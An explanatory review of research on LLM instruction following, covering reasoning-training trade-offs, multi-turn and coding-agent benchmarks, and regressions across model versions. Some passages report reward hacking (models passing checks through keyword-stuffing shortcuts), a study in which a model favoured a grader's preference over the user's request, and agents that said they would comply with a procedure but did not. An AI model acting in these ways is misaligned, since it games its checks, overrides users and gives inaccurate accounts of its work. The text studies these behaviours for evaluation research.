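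Kwon and colleagues suspect that RLVR is responsible, since it rewards the answer without checking the reasoning. Their comparison can't test this because it doesn't include the models from before that training. They did show that a short round of training on reasoning that obeyed instructions can help. It raised compliance in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. More training raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. Most users will care less about whether the reasoning follows instructions than about the final answer, and many commercial products don't show the full reasoning.

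### Rewarding the model for following instructions

If training that rewards only correct answers makes a model worse at following instructions, developers can also reward it for following them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *VERIF*, using about 22,000 instructions with an average of six constraints each. A program checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judged everything else, such as style. The reward was the average of the two results.

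A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek went from following every instruction in 59.9% of IFEval prompts to doing so in 75.6%. Another small model, an early version of Ai2's Tulu 3, rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. Both also got better at following system prompts and instructions over several turns of conversation, which the training data didn't cover. Their scores on general tests mostly held steady or rose. The DeepSeek model's score on hard mathematics fell from 35.0% to 33.6%, but it gained three points on easier problems.

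Before the training, both models' pass@64 on IFEval was more than 20 points higher than their pass@1. Given 64 attempts, they could already follow most of the instructions they failed on a single attempt, so training had plenty of successes to reinforce.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, did not use a stronger model as a judge. They gave a model an instruction, then the same instruction with one more constraint. The second answer probably meets the new constraint and the first probably doesn't, so they used such pairs to train a small classifier to recognise the difference. They then rewarded the model for satisfying the classifier and a set of programmed checks, and mixed in mathematics and science problems to preserve its reasoning ability.

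The table compares one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before reasoning training, after it, and after subsequent training on constraints. All three tests in the table measure instruction following.

| Stage | IFEval | FollowBench | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 73.9 | 55.1 | 66.1 |
| After reasoning training | 72.3 | 49.4 | 63.3 |
| After rewards for constraints | 83.9 | 52.7 | 66.7 |

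Reasoning training lowered the model's scores on IFEval, ComplexBench and FollowBench. Rewarding the model for following constraints then raised its IFEval score above the original level, only just restored its ComplexBench score, and recovered a little over half the loss on FollowBench. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge rose slightly at both stages. For another model, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, that average stayed at 52.0, although scores on the two AIME tests fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

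*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of RLVR, cites training experiments by IFBench's makers as evidence that the method can improve precise instruction following even on unfamiliar constraints. The review recommends that developers either include instructions in the reward or test them separately. Chang and colleagues' training on steering error, described in the previous section, also improved a model at what its reward measured.

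The rewards can also lead a model to pass the checks without writing a useful answer. Wei and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions using only programmed checks, and had another language model review its answers. The share that relied on shortcuts, such as very short text or required keywords piled together, grew from 4.5% to 40.1% during training. By the end, 73.5% of the answers that passed the checks relied on such shortcuts. A model trained this way would score well on IFEval but be of little use for ordinary writing tasks, such as a letter to a landlord.

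Adding a judge for content and style, as Peng and colleagues did, should reduce the problem. In their experiments, removing either the judge or the programmed checks made the results clearly worse.

Training a model with good rewards for two separate skills doesn't guarantee that it will show both in one answer. Wei and colleagues retested versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on 290 problems from MathIF. The table shows how often an answer was correct, how often it followed every constraint, and how often it did both.

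| Version | Correct | Constraints followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Trained on mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| Trained on instructions | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

Each kind of training raised the score for the skill it targeted by 11 to 18 points, but raised the combined score by only 2 to 5. ReasonIF reported similar results. The combined score, in the last column, is the one that matters to someone who needs the right answer in the right format, and a benchmark that scores the two skills separately doesn't report it.

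### Does the trade-off persist in 2026?

The mathematics-trained model in that table followed constraints as often as its base model did. This differs from the result of MathIF's original training runs a year earlier, on a model of similar size. The two groups used different models and training data, so neither result disproves the other, but reasoning training evidently doesn't have to reduce instruction following.

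Other recent evidence comes from models that can reason before answering or answer directly. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning could make them worse at following instructions. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested this again on nine models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the prompt or the model. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Of four Hunyuan models, from Tencent, one scored the same with reasoning and three scored 1.5 to 3.3 points higher.

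Although the average changes were small, between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Reasoning helped with constraints that need planning across the whole answer, such as a set number of sections, and hurt with those where one stray character means failure, such as a ban on commas. In the Qwen3 models, the first group improved by 5.3 points and the second fell by 8.5. Part of the fall came from longer answers, which give a model more chances to break a constraint. The fall was only about two points among pairs of answers with similar lengths. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which makes the pattern in those models less convincing, but the same groups gave the same pattern in all four Hunyuan models.

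Reasoning helped more clearly in Indian languages, where *IndicIFEval* (2026) reports gains of about 5 to 8 points for most sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning first may help a model understand an instruction in a language it knows less well.

Switching reasoning on or off, however, only shows its effect while a model answers, and doesn't undo the training that taught the model to reason. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes a tension between reasoning models and strict instruction following, but its examples, OpenAI's o1 series and DeepSeek-R1, are old. For leading models of 2026, the closest thing to a controlled comparison is in LIFT, where GLM-5.3 did worse than GLM-5.2 on whole-document rules, although both have the same base model. Nobody outside the company knows which part of the post-training caused this.

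There is little sign that the trade-off in average instruction following is unavoidable, and good evidence that rewarding small models for meeting constraints can offset it. There is more recent evidence that what a model can produce in many attempts narrows. Oh and colleagues found this in Gemma 4 and, more mildly, in Qwen3.5. Outsiders can't repeat either kind of test on Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini because their developers don't release the base models.

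### When the grader and the user disagree

Training might also make a model less steerable by teaching it to meet the standards of the grader, the program or model that scores its answers. If those standards differ from the user's request, the model may ignore the request.

In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, asked a model from late in a training run for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray technical data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

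A single case like this could result from confusion about which text to obey. To measure the tendency properly, the researchers changed what two copies of the model believed by training each on invented articles and papers about how graders score code. One copy's documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, and users who want ordinary loops. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks.

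The measure is how much more often the first copy used the compact style than the second. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the copies followed the users instead, the gap would be negative. Further versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small. So the training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just more impressionable in general.

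This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can pull a model away from what it believes users want. But the training run targeted only capabilities, with no safety training, and OpenAI never released these intermediate versions. The choice between two kinds of loop is also minor, and the model learned the users' wishes from training documents. The odd-number case was the only one in which a grader's preference conflicted with a request in the prompt. How often a finished assistant overrides a real user for this reason remains unknown. The released version of GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers used to check their method, did favour the grader's preference by an average of 33 points on the same choice of coding style. A version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had deliberately trained to cheat its graders favoured it by 86 points.

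## Tests in conversations and coding projects

Most of the tests described so far put the whole request into one prompt, but people often spread a request over several messages. A tenant might ask for a letter to a landlord, mention after reading the draft that the landlord reads English slowly, and two messages later ask to add a deadline. In a coding project, some instructions are in a file that somebody wrote months ago and nobody repeats. The model has to combine instructions from different places and sometimes notice that one is missing.

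### One task in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits tasks from ordinary benchmarks into pieces. In one school problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready, then adds one fact per message, ending with the melting. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours, and has to abandon that answer when it learns about the melting.

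Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions covering six kinds of task, split each across several messages, and ran it ten times on 15 models. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which fact to reveal next and how to phrase it. Splitting the task lowered scores by an average of 39%, although the paper's introduction describes a smaller fall, from 90% to 65%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.2 to 64.3 on mathematics and from 97.8 to 36.3 on tasks that involve calling software functions. An ordinary single-attempt benchmark would have recorded only the higher scores. The split version did give models one advantage, because they could try an answer after every message and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

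The rewording wasn't the problem, since the models kept 95% of their original scores when they received the same pieces as a list in a single prompt. In conversations, the models could often still do the task, but they were much less reliable. The score that a model reached in its top 10% of runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

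The table shows how GPT-4o did on four of the six kinds of task when the information arrived in different ways.

| How GPT-4o received the task | Score |
|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then everything again at the end | 76.6 |

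Repeating everything at the end recovered only about half of the loss. The final message contains the same facts as the list in the second row, so something earlier in the conversation must still have lowered performance. Laban and colleagues attribute this largely to models answering too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then building on their own wrong answers.

### Repeats on newer models

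Laban's team later reran the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently repeated the experiment with five models on the same six kinds of task, and also found losses in every model. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Luna lost less than GPT-4o, which suggests some progress at OpenAI. But GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so differences in set-up changed its result by more than the gap between the two models. Figures from the two experiments shouldn't be compared directly.

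Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They replayed 2,973 conversations with the same user messages, but replaced every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but they rose by 22.3 points on function calls and fell by 13.3 on code. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, half of the conversations that had failed now succeeded, and 15% of those that had succeeded now failed. Removing earlier replies probably helps when they contain wrong function calls and hurts when they contain unfinished code that the model could build on.

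When a conversation goes wrong, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarize all the requests and starting a new chat with that summary, according to The Decoder. Such a summary is similar to the list in GPT-4o's table, and that list worked nearly as well as the original prompt.

### Users who change their minds

Laban's simulated users add facts but never retract them. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses scripts in which users also revise details and switch tasks. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change that to Brooklyn, and then want to book a table. By the end of each script, the user wants exactly what the original benchmark task required, so the benchmark's own checker can score the final answer.

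The main test has two additions, two revisions and two switches, spread over up to seven messages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the original single prompt and with the changing conversation.

| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Web-style search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
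| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |

The three OpenAI models are successive versions, and on mathematics the newest does no better than the oldest. All three solve the school-level problems in this test almost perfectly from a single prompt, so the errors come from losing track of what the user currently wants. On search, the newest version does much better than the other two.

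The software column needs more careful interpretation. GPT 5.1's zero is mostly due to the test's limit of 100 tool calls per message, which the model used up looking through files. Tack and colleagues gave two other models 200 calls because those models hit the limit so often. The test also had only 50 repair tasks, so GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks.

### Asking before answering

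If early guesses make a model perform worse, it should do better by asking for the missing facts first. Laban's experiment can't measure this directly, because the simulated user reveals another piece of information after each reply, whether or not the model asked for it. A question therefore helps here only by replacing a premature answer.

The experiment does give a rough upper limit on the gain from asking questions. If GPT-4o had replied to the first message with a question and the user had responded with every remaining detail, its score would probably have been close to the 90.9 it achieved with the list, instead of 59.1. Real users would leave things out, so the real gain would be smaller. A proper test would need a user who holds details back until the model asks, like the customers in the office tasks described earlier, and a second run in which the model isn't allowed to ask.

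If a model saw only the first message about Jay, an ordinary single-attempt benchmark would mark the question "How many snowballs does he need?" and the answer "three hours" as equally wrong. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that training also discourages such questions. Developers reward helpful answers and often penalise evasive ones, so a model with too little information does best by assuming what a typical user would want. This is plausible, but they infer it from how developers usually train assistants and don't test it by changing the training.

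### Constraints that accumulate

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) spreads constraints over a conversation and checks whether the final answer meets all of them. The 1,245 tasks about format each have four to ten user messages and one to three constraints from IFBench, and a program checks these constraints. The other 1,471 tasks cover instructions such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. They have a median of six criteria per task, and language models judge most of the criteria. The benchmark includes only tasks for which a strong model produced at least one fully correct answer in eight attempts.

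Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on format, meeting every constraint in 48.4% of tasks, compared with an average of 25.1% across the 14 models. Scores were much higher on the other half, ranging from 53.0% to 76.5%, with Claude Opus 4.6 first. Its lead deserves some caution because Opus 4.6 also wrote those tasks, supplied the answers that let them pass the filter, and was one of the three judges.

Conversation length made no difference, and models followed a constraint from the first message as often as one from the last. The average success rate fell from 33.4% with one format constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely improved on Sonnet 4.5.

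This seems to contradict Laban's finding that conversations make models worse, but the tests differ. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, a strong model wrote all the earlier replies in advance, so the tested model never has to recover from its own bad start. The late messages also add requirements to a task that is already clear, whereas in Laban's test they change what the right answer is. The results suggest that 2026 models rarely drop instructions over ten messages, but still have trouble correcting an interpretation they have already acted on. Longer conversations may be different, since Xu and colleagues cite another benchmark, SEQUOR, in which accuracy falls over 50 messages.

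Seven of the open models were also tested on IFBench itself, where the constraints come in a single prompt. They ranked in much the same order but scored about twice as high. Someone choosing a model from the single-prompt scores would therefore have picked roughly the right one but greatly overestimated how often it would succeed.

Progress on conversations has also varied between developers. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge Update* reports that on MultiChallenge, a fixed set of difficult conversations, Gemini models nearly doubled their score from the earliest to the latest generation. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored only 0.2 points above GPT-5 Thinking, and Claude models improved least. The best score was 65.67, from Gemini 3 Pro, so these results date from well before the current models.

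### Can simulated users and model judges be trusted?

When a language model plays the user, it can omit or garble a fact, and the resulting failure counts against the tested model. Laban and colleagues read several hundred of their conversations and found errors by the simulator or the scoring software in fewer than 5%. The errors hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%, far too few to explain a 39% drop. Tack and colleagues used scripted users and a benchmark's original checker, and the models still performed worse.

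Liu and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that Laban's simulated user is unrealistically passive. When the model assumes something false, the user just reveals the next fact, which the model may take as approval. A real tenant would say "no, keep the dates". Laban and colleagues argue that their simulation is too easy in other respects, since the user always supplies all the facts and stays on topic. Both points are reasonable, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

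Liu and colleagues go further and claim that better training alone can't solve the problem, because the user's messages don't contain enough information. This doesn't fit Laban's test very well, because the models have all the information by the last message, and they succeed when they get the same facts as a list.

Evidence from real users supports the same conclusion but is less controlled. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions that patients asked. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 51.9. The second questions may simply be harder, though, and a language model scored the answers.

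The choice of judge affects absolute scores more than rankings. When Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same answers, a model's score varied by about seven points on average, but the judges ranked the models almost identically. A five-point difference between two models is therefore some evidence that one is better if the same judges scored both, but very little evidence if the scores come from separate papers.

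### The rules of a coding project

A coding agent works inside a scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, edit them and run commands. Its instructions come from several places at once, including the scaffold's system prompt, the user's messages, notes saved from earlier sessions and files of project rules. Some users complain that agents ignore these rule files. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 tasks in 34 coding environments, using three scaffolds. Judge models compared a record of everything each agent did with a checklist. The checklists contain 7,098 items, about 33 per task.

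The models passed between 79.8% and 85.6% of the individual checks. But the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed every check on only 28.1% of tasks, and the weakest did so on 9.7%. If Opus 4.5 had failed checks independently and at the same rate everywhere, it would have passed every check on fewer than 1% of tasks, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. This is better for users than one or two broken rules in every piece of work.

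Ding and colleagues' results suggest that agents follow most of a project's instructions but seldom all of them. The paper describes this as a gap between solving tasks and following rules, but its two main scores don't quite measure that gap. Both are based on items from the same checklist, and neither separately measures whether the finished code worked.

MiniMax-M2.1 followed every instruction on 18.2% of tasks, nearly twice the 9.8% of its predecessor, MiniMax-M2, although MiniMax helped to build the benchmark. Opus 4.5's score ranged from 25.9% to 31.3%, depending on which of the three judges marked it.

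### Instructions about how to work

Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench usually run hidden tests on the finished code. If a user tells an agent to open each file individually, without using a script, these tests can't show whether the agent obeyed, which an auditor may need to know.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, May 2026) examined this kind of instruction in 13 experiments with 2,031 sessions. In the main experiment, six models had 50 files to check and could read them one at a time or in a batch. None of the models read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions with the default wording, even though they usually said they would comply.

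The paper summarises that default wording as "check these files", which doesn't specify opening them one by one. With the wording "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 93% of sessions, Mistral Small in 90% and Llama 3.3 in only 10%. GPT-4o never complied. Telling Claude that the deadline was tomorrow also raised its compliance from 0% to 100%, even though a deadline is a reason to hurry, so the wording evidently affected more than the models' understanding of the instruction.

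The models followed the steps in only 4% of sessions when the procedure was to find personal data, mask it and then analyse the file, but they recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions when required to. A single correction from the user fixed the file-reading problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it, so these models were much easier to steer than the headline result suggests.

The paper is weak evidence about how often agents ignore procedures. Shin, its only author, ran most conditions just five to ten times and used models that were old by the time the paper appeared. Shin's proof that the problem is inevitable assumes that training rewards only what a model writes, but developers can also reward what an agent does. The paper's claim that no earlier benchmark checked whether agents followed a procedure is also too strong, since OctoBench had been checking agents' recorded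 actions since January. Its most convincing point is that a log of an agent's actions shows whether it followed a procedure, while the agent's own account may not.

### Patches that pass the tests

People don't always ask for everything they want from code. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, expect a patch (a proposed change) to follow the project's conventions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. The review focused on patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

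The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed. This figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they approved only 68% of the human patches that the projects had previously accepted. Without the adjustment, they approved between a third and a half of the AI patches.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included broken conventions. The code quality category combines verbose code, bad style and failure to follow the project's standards, so the share of rejections due to conventions alone is unknown. Other patches broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so a model can score higher on benchmarks without getting worse at what maintainers want.

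The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. METR thinks that better prompts could fix many of the problems. The study therefore measures what agents do by default, and gives little evidence of how well they would respond to a maintainer's feedback. The newest model tested is from 2025. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that the best models scored 96–97% on SWE-bench Verified by July 2026, but those scores can't show whether maintainers would now accept more of the patches.

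The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write them to confirm a particular change, while the issue describing the problem often comes out of a long discussion, so the description and the tests don't always match. A model can then follow the written request and still fail. To look for such cases, METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. In these three projects, at least, far more unwanted patches passed the tests than acceptable patches failed them.

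## Running the same prompts on successive versions

A company whose software runs on GPT-5.5 can switch to GPT-5.6 Sol by changing the model's name in its code. Researchers can imitate this switch by sending the same prompts, with the same settings, to both versions. This test can't show why the versions respond differently, but it comes closest to measuring how responses change for a user who changes only the name.

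The old version can have an advantage, because people adjust their prompts to suit the model they already use. If a prompt works worse on the new version, the new version may be harder to steer, or it may only need different wording.

### Why one run per prompt misleads

If two versions of a model both succeed on a prompt 60% of the time, a tester who runs the prompt once on each has a 24% chance of seeing the old version succeed and the new one fail. That looks like a regression even though the success rate hasn't changed. A single run can also hide a real regression. If the success rate falls from 90% to 50%, the chance of seeing a success followed by a failure is only 45%.

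*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how often single runs miss real changes and how often they show changes that could be noise, using 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions on small versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Ten runs per question showed which success rates had reliably changed. Single runs missed 42% of those changes, and 25% of the changes they did show were within the range of noise. (The 25% is a share of the questions that single runs flagged as changed, although the abstract describes it as a share of unchanged questions.) Some of the disagreement may come from the settings, because the ten runs drew words at random and the single runs always took the most likely one.

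### Early comparisons

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They gave each version 50 programming problems and told it to write only code. The share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. With those marks removed, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March ones, so the code itself had improved.

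In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its score fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June, apparently because the June version wrote "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]". But in a program that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, the June version got 37.8% right, compared with 1.2% for the March version. The March version had sometimes found the right answer but had not used the format the program needed.

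Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments on five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. They counted every move from an older model to a newer one as an update. Across these updates, 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model lost accuracy, and 55% of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others. The best of the four prompts on one version may therefore not be the best on the next.

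Accuracy on one of the two datasets mostly reflects how often a model labeled harmless comments toxic, because only 41 of the 1,000 comments in that dataset were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have been right 95.9% of the time, more often than any combination of model and prompt in the study.

The effect of updating a model can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. On one of their two test sets, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with human graders from 60.3% to 38.7% with one prompt, but raised it from 50.4% to 51.4% with another.

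Despite the first prompt's large drop, the correlation between GPT-5 mini's grades and the human ones hardly changed, from 0.550 to 0.544. The model apparently told good passages from bad ones about as well as before, but used the scale differently. This would matter a lot for software that keeps only passages graded 2 or higher, but much less for software that ranks passages by grade.

### GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

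In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for 135,000 answers in total. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and the 300 prompts of IFBench, which set constraints that a program can check. They collected the answers in July and August 2026. They set reasoning effort to medium throughout and changed only the name of the model.

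They counted a change in an item's success rate as reliable if it was at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test (Fisher's exact test, with a correction that aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the items flagged). An item that fell from 45 successes in 50 runs to 30 would count as a reliable regression, but one that fell from 45 to 40 wouldn't, even if the change was real.

To check the rule, Xu and Wu pooled each item's results from two versions and split them at random, so that any difference was due to chance. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and in at least 95% of these trials the rule flagged no items.

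The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, and the share of items that reliably improved or regressed.

| Update | Test | Change in average | Improved | Regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
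| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, the newer version did better on some prompts and worse on others. For example, GPT-5.5 had a higher average than GPT-5.4 on all three tests but did reliably worse on 25 of the 300 IFBench prompts. A company that depended on prompts like those would have gotten worse results after upgrading.

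With strict checking, the average IFBench scores were 62.8% for GPT-5.4, 64.6% for GPT-5.5 and 60.7% for Sol. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, 40 prompts reliably regressed and 20 improved. If regressions and improvements were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen about one time in 70. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, 40 regressed and 32 improved, a difference that could easily be chance. So Sol probably follows this kind of constraint less exactly than GPT-5.5, as it also did on LIFT, but the results don't show a steady decline over the three versions.

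Sol's outputs on IFBench were also longer, averaging 1,453 tokens compared with 982 for GPT-5.5. Most of the increase came from a minority of very long responses, since the median token count for the prompt and response together rose only from 992 to 1,118.

Xu and Wu simulated testing each item only once by picking one of the 50 runs at random for each item and model. Of the 202 reliable regressions across the nine comparisons, only 87 appeared in the single runs as a success followed by a failure, and 10 appeared as a failure followed by a success. The 87 made up about half of the 175 apparent regressions in the single runs. Another eight were items that had reliably improved.

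The shares in the table are probably higher than most users would see. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models often succeed on some runs and fail on others. They rejected IFEval because only 8 of the 30 prompts they tried gave such mixed results. An application with mostly easy requests would have fewer prompts whose results could change. All three models come from one company, so other developers' updates may have different effects.

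There is no simple way to predict which prompts a new version will answer worse than the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined updates within model families on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, but comparisons of the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code.

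### A person reading and a program parsing

Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench's strict check but only 0.04 points lower on the loose check, which allows extras such as bold marks or an introductory line. Loose scores changed very little over two updates, from about 69.1% for GPT-5.4 to about 69.7% for both GPT-5.5 and Sol. But the share of answers that passed only the loose check rose from 5.1% for GPT-5.5 to 9.0% for Sol.

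Someone reading the answers might not notice a change in format, but a program that expects an exact format may reject them, which makes the update a regression for the program's owner.

The owner can often fix this by having the program remove formatting marks before it reads the answer, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4's code. But the owner first has to find out what has changed, and has no reason to look if the average score hardly moves.

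Even with a steady average loose score, answers to some prompts may have become better for readers and others worse. Loose checking passes some answers that break the instruction, and Xu and Wu classified individual prompts only under strict scoring, so the loose scores don't rule this out.

### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Few prompts state everything their writers want. For example, the developer of a travel assistant might ask for a friendly tone but not mention visas, because the current model always covers them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) tests what happens to such unstated requirements when the model changes.

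Researchers compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of them, and programs and a language model then checked the answers against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

Yang and colleagues then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Most results improved or stayed about the same after an update, but 22.9% got worse. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements, affecting 5.9% of them. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that were easy to skim.

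A model can therefore follow instructions better and still break an application. Suppose the travel assistant's prompt states three requirements, and the developer also relies on the model to mention visas without being told to. The old version meets each stated requirement 90% of the time and mentions visas 95% of the time. The new version meets each stated requirement 98% of the time but mentions visas only 60% of the time. A test of instruction following would record only the improvement on the stated requirements. But if failures are independent, the share of answers that do all four falls from 69% to 56%.

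Anthropic warned of a change like this when it said customers might have to ask Claude 4 for the "above and beyond" behaviour of its predecessors. A model that does exactly what the prompt says may be easier to steer but may also stop doing useful things that nobody asked for.

Developers could try to state every requirement, but models follow each one less reliably when the list is long. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 79.7%. LIFT results suggest that leading models from 2026 handle long lists much better, so this is now a weaker reason not to state every requirement.

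Yang and colleagues suggest leaving out requirements that a model already meets by default, and they built a tool that chooses which ones to state. It raised Llama's performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. However, the requirements the tool leaves out are then unstated, which puts them most at risk in the next update. The researchers therefore suggest testing the whole list continually, stated or not, and choosing again when the model changes. A developer who can't do that is probably safer leaving the redundant instructions in.

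The study may overstate how much users would mind these losses, because a language model proposed most of the requirements and a requirement stayed on the list if just one of three people considered it important. All six models date from 2024.

### Moving a tuned prompt to another model

Companies sometimes tune a prompt by testing many wordings and keeping the one that scores best. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, studied what happens when they then change the model. Let $A(M,p)$ be the score of model $M$ with prompt $p$. If $p^*_{\text{old}}$ is the best prompt for the old model and $p^*_{\text{new}}$ the best for the new one, the transfer gap is

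$$\Delta = A(M_{\text{new}},\,p^*_{\text{old}})-A(M_{\text{new}},\,p^*_{\text{new}}).$$

In the paper's main example, a company moves from GPT-4o to o3. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, o3 solves 92.3% of the problems with the prompt carried over from GPT-4o and 98.4% with a prompt tuned for o3, a difference of 6.1 points.

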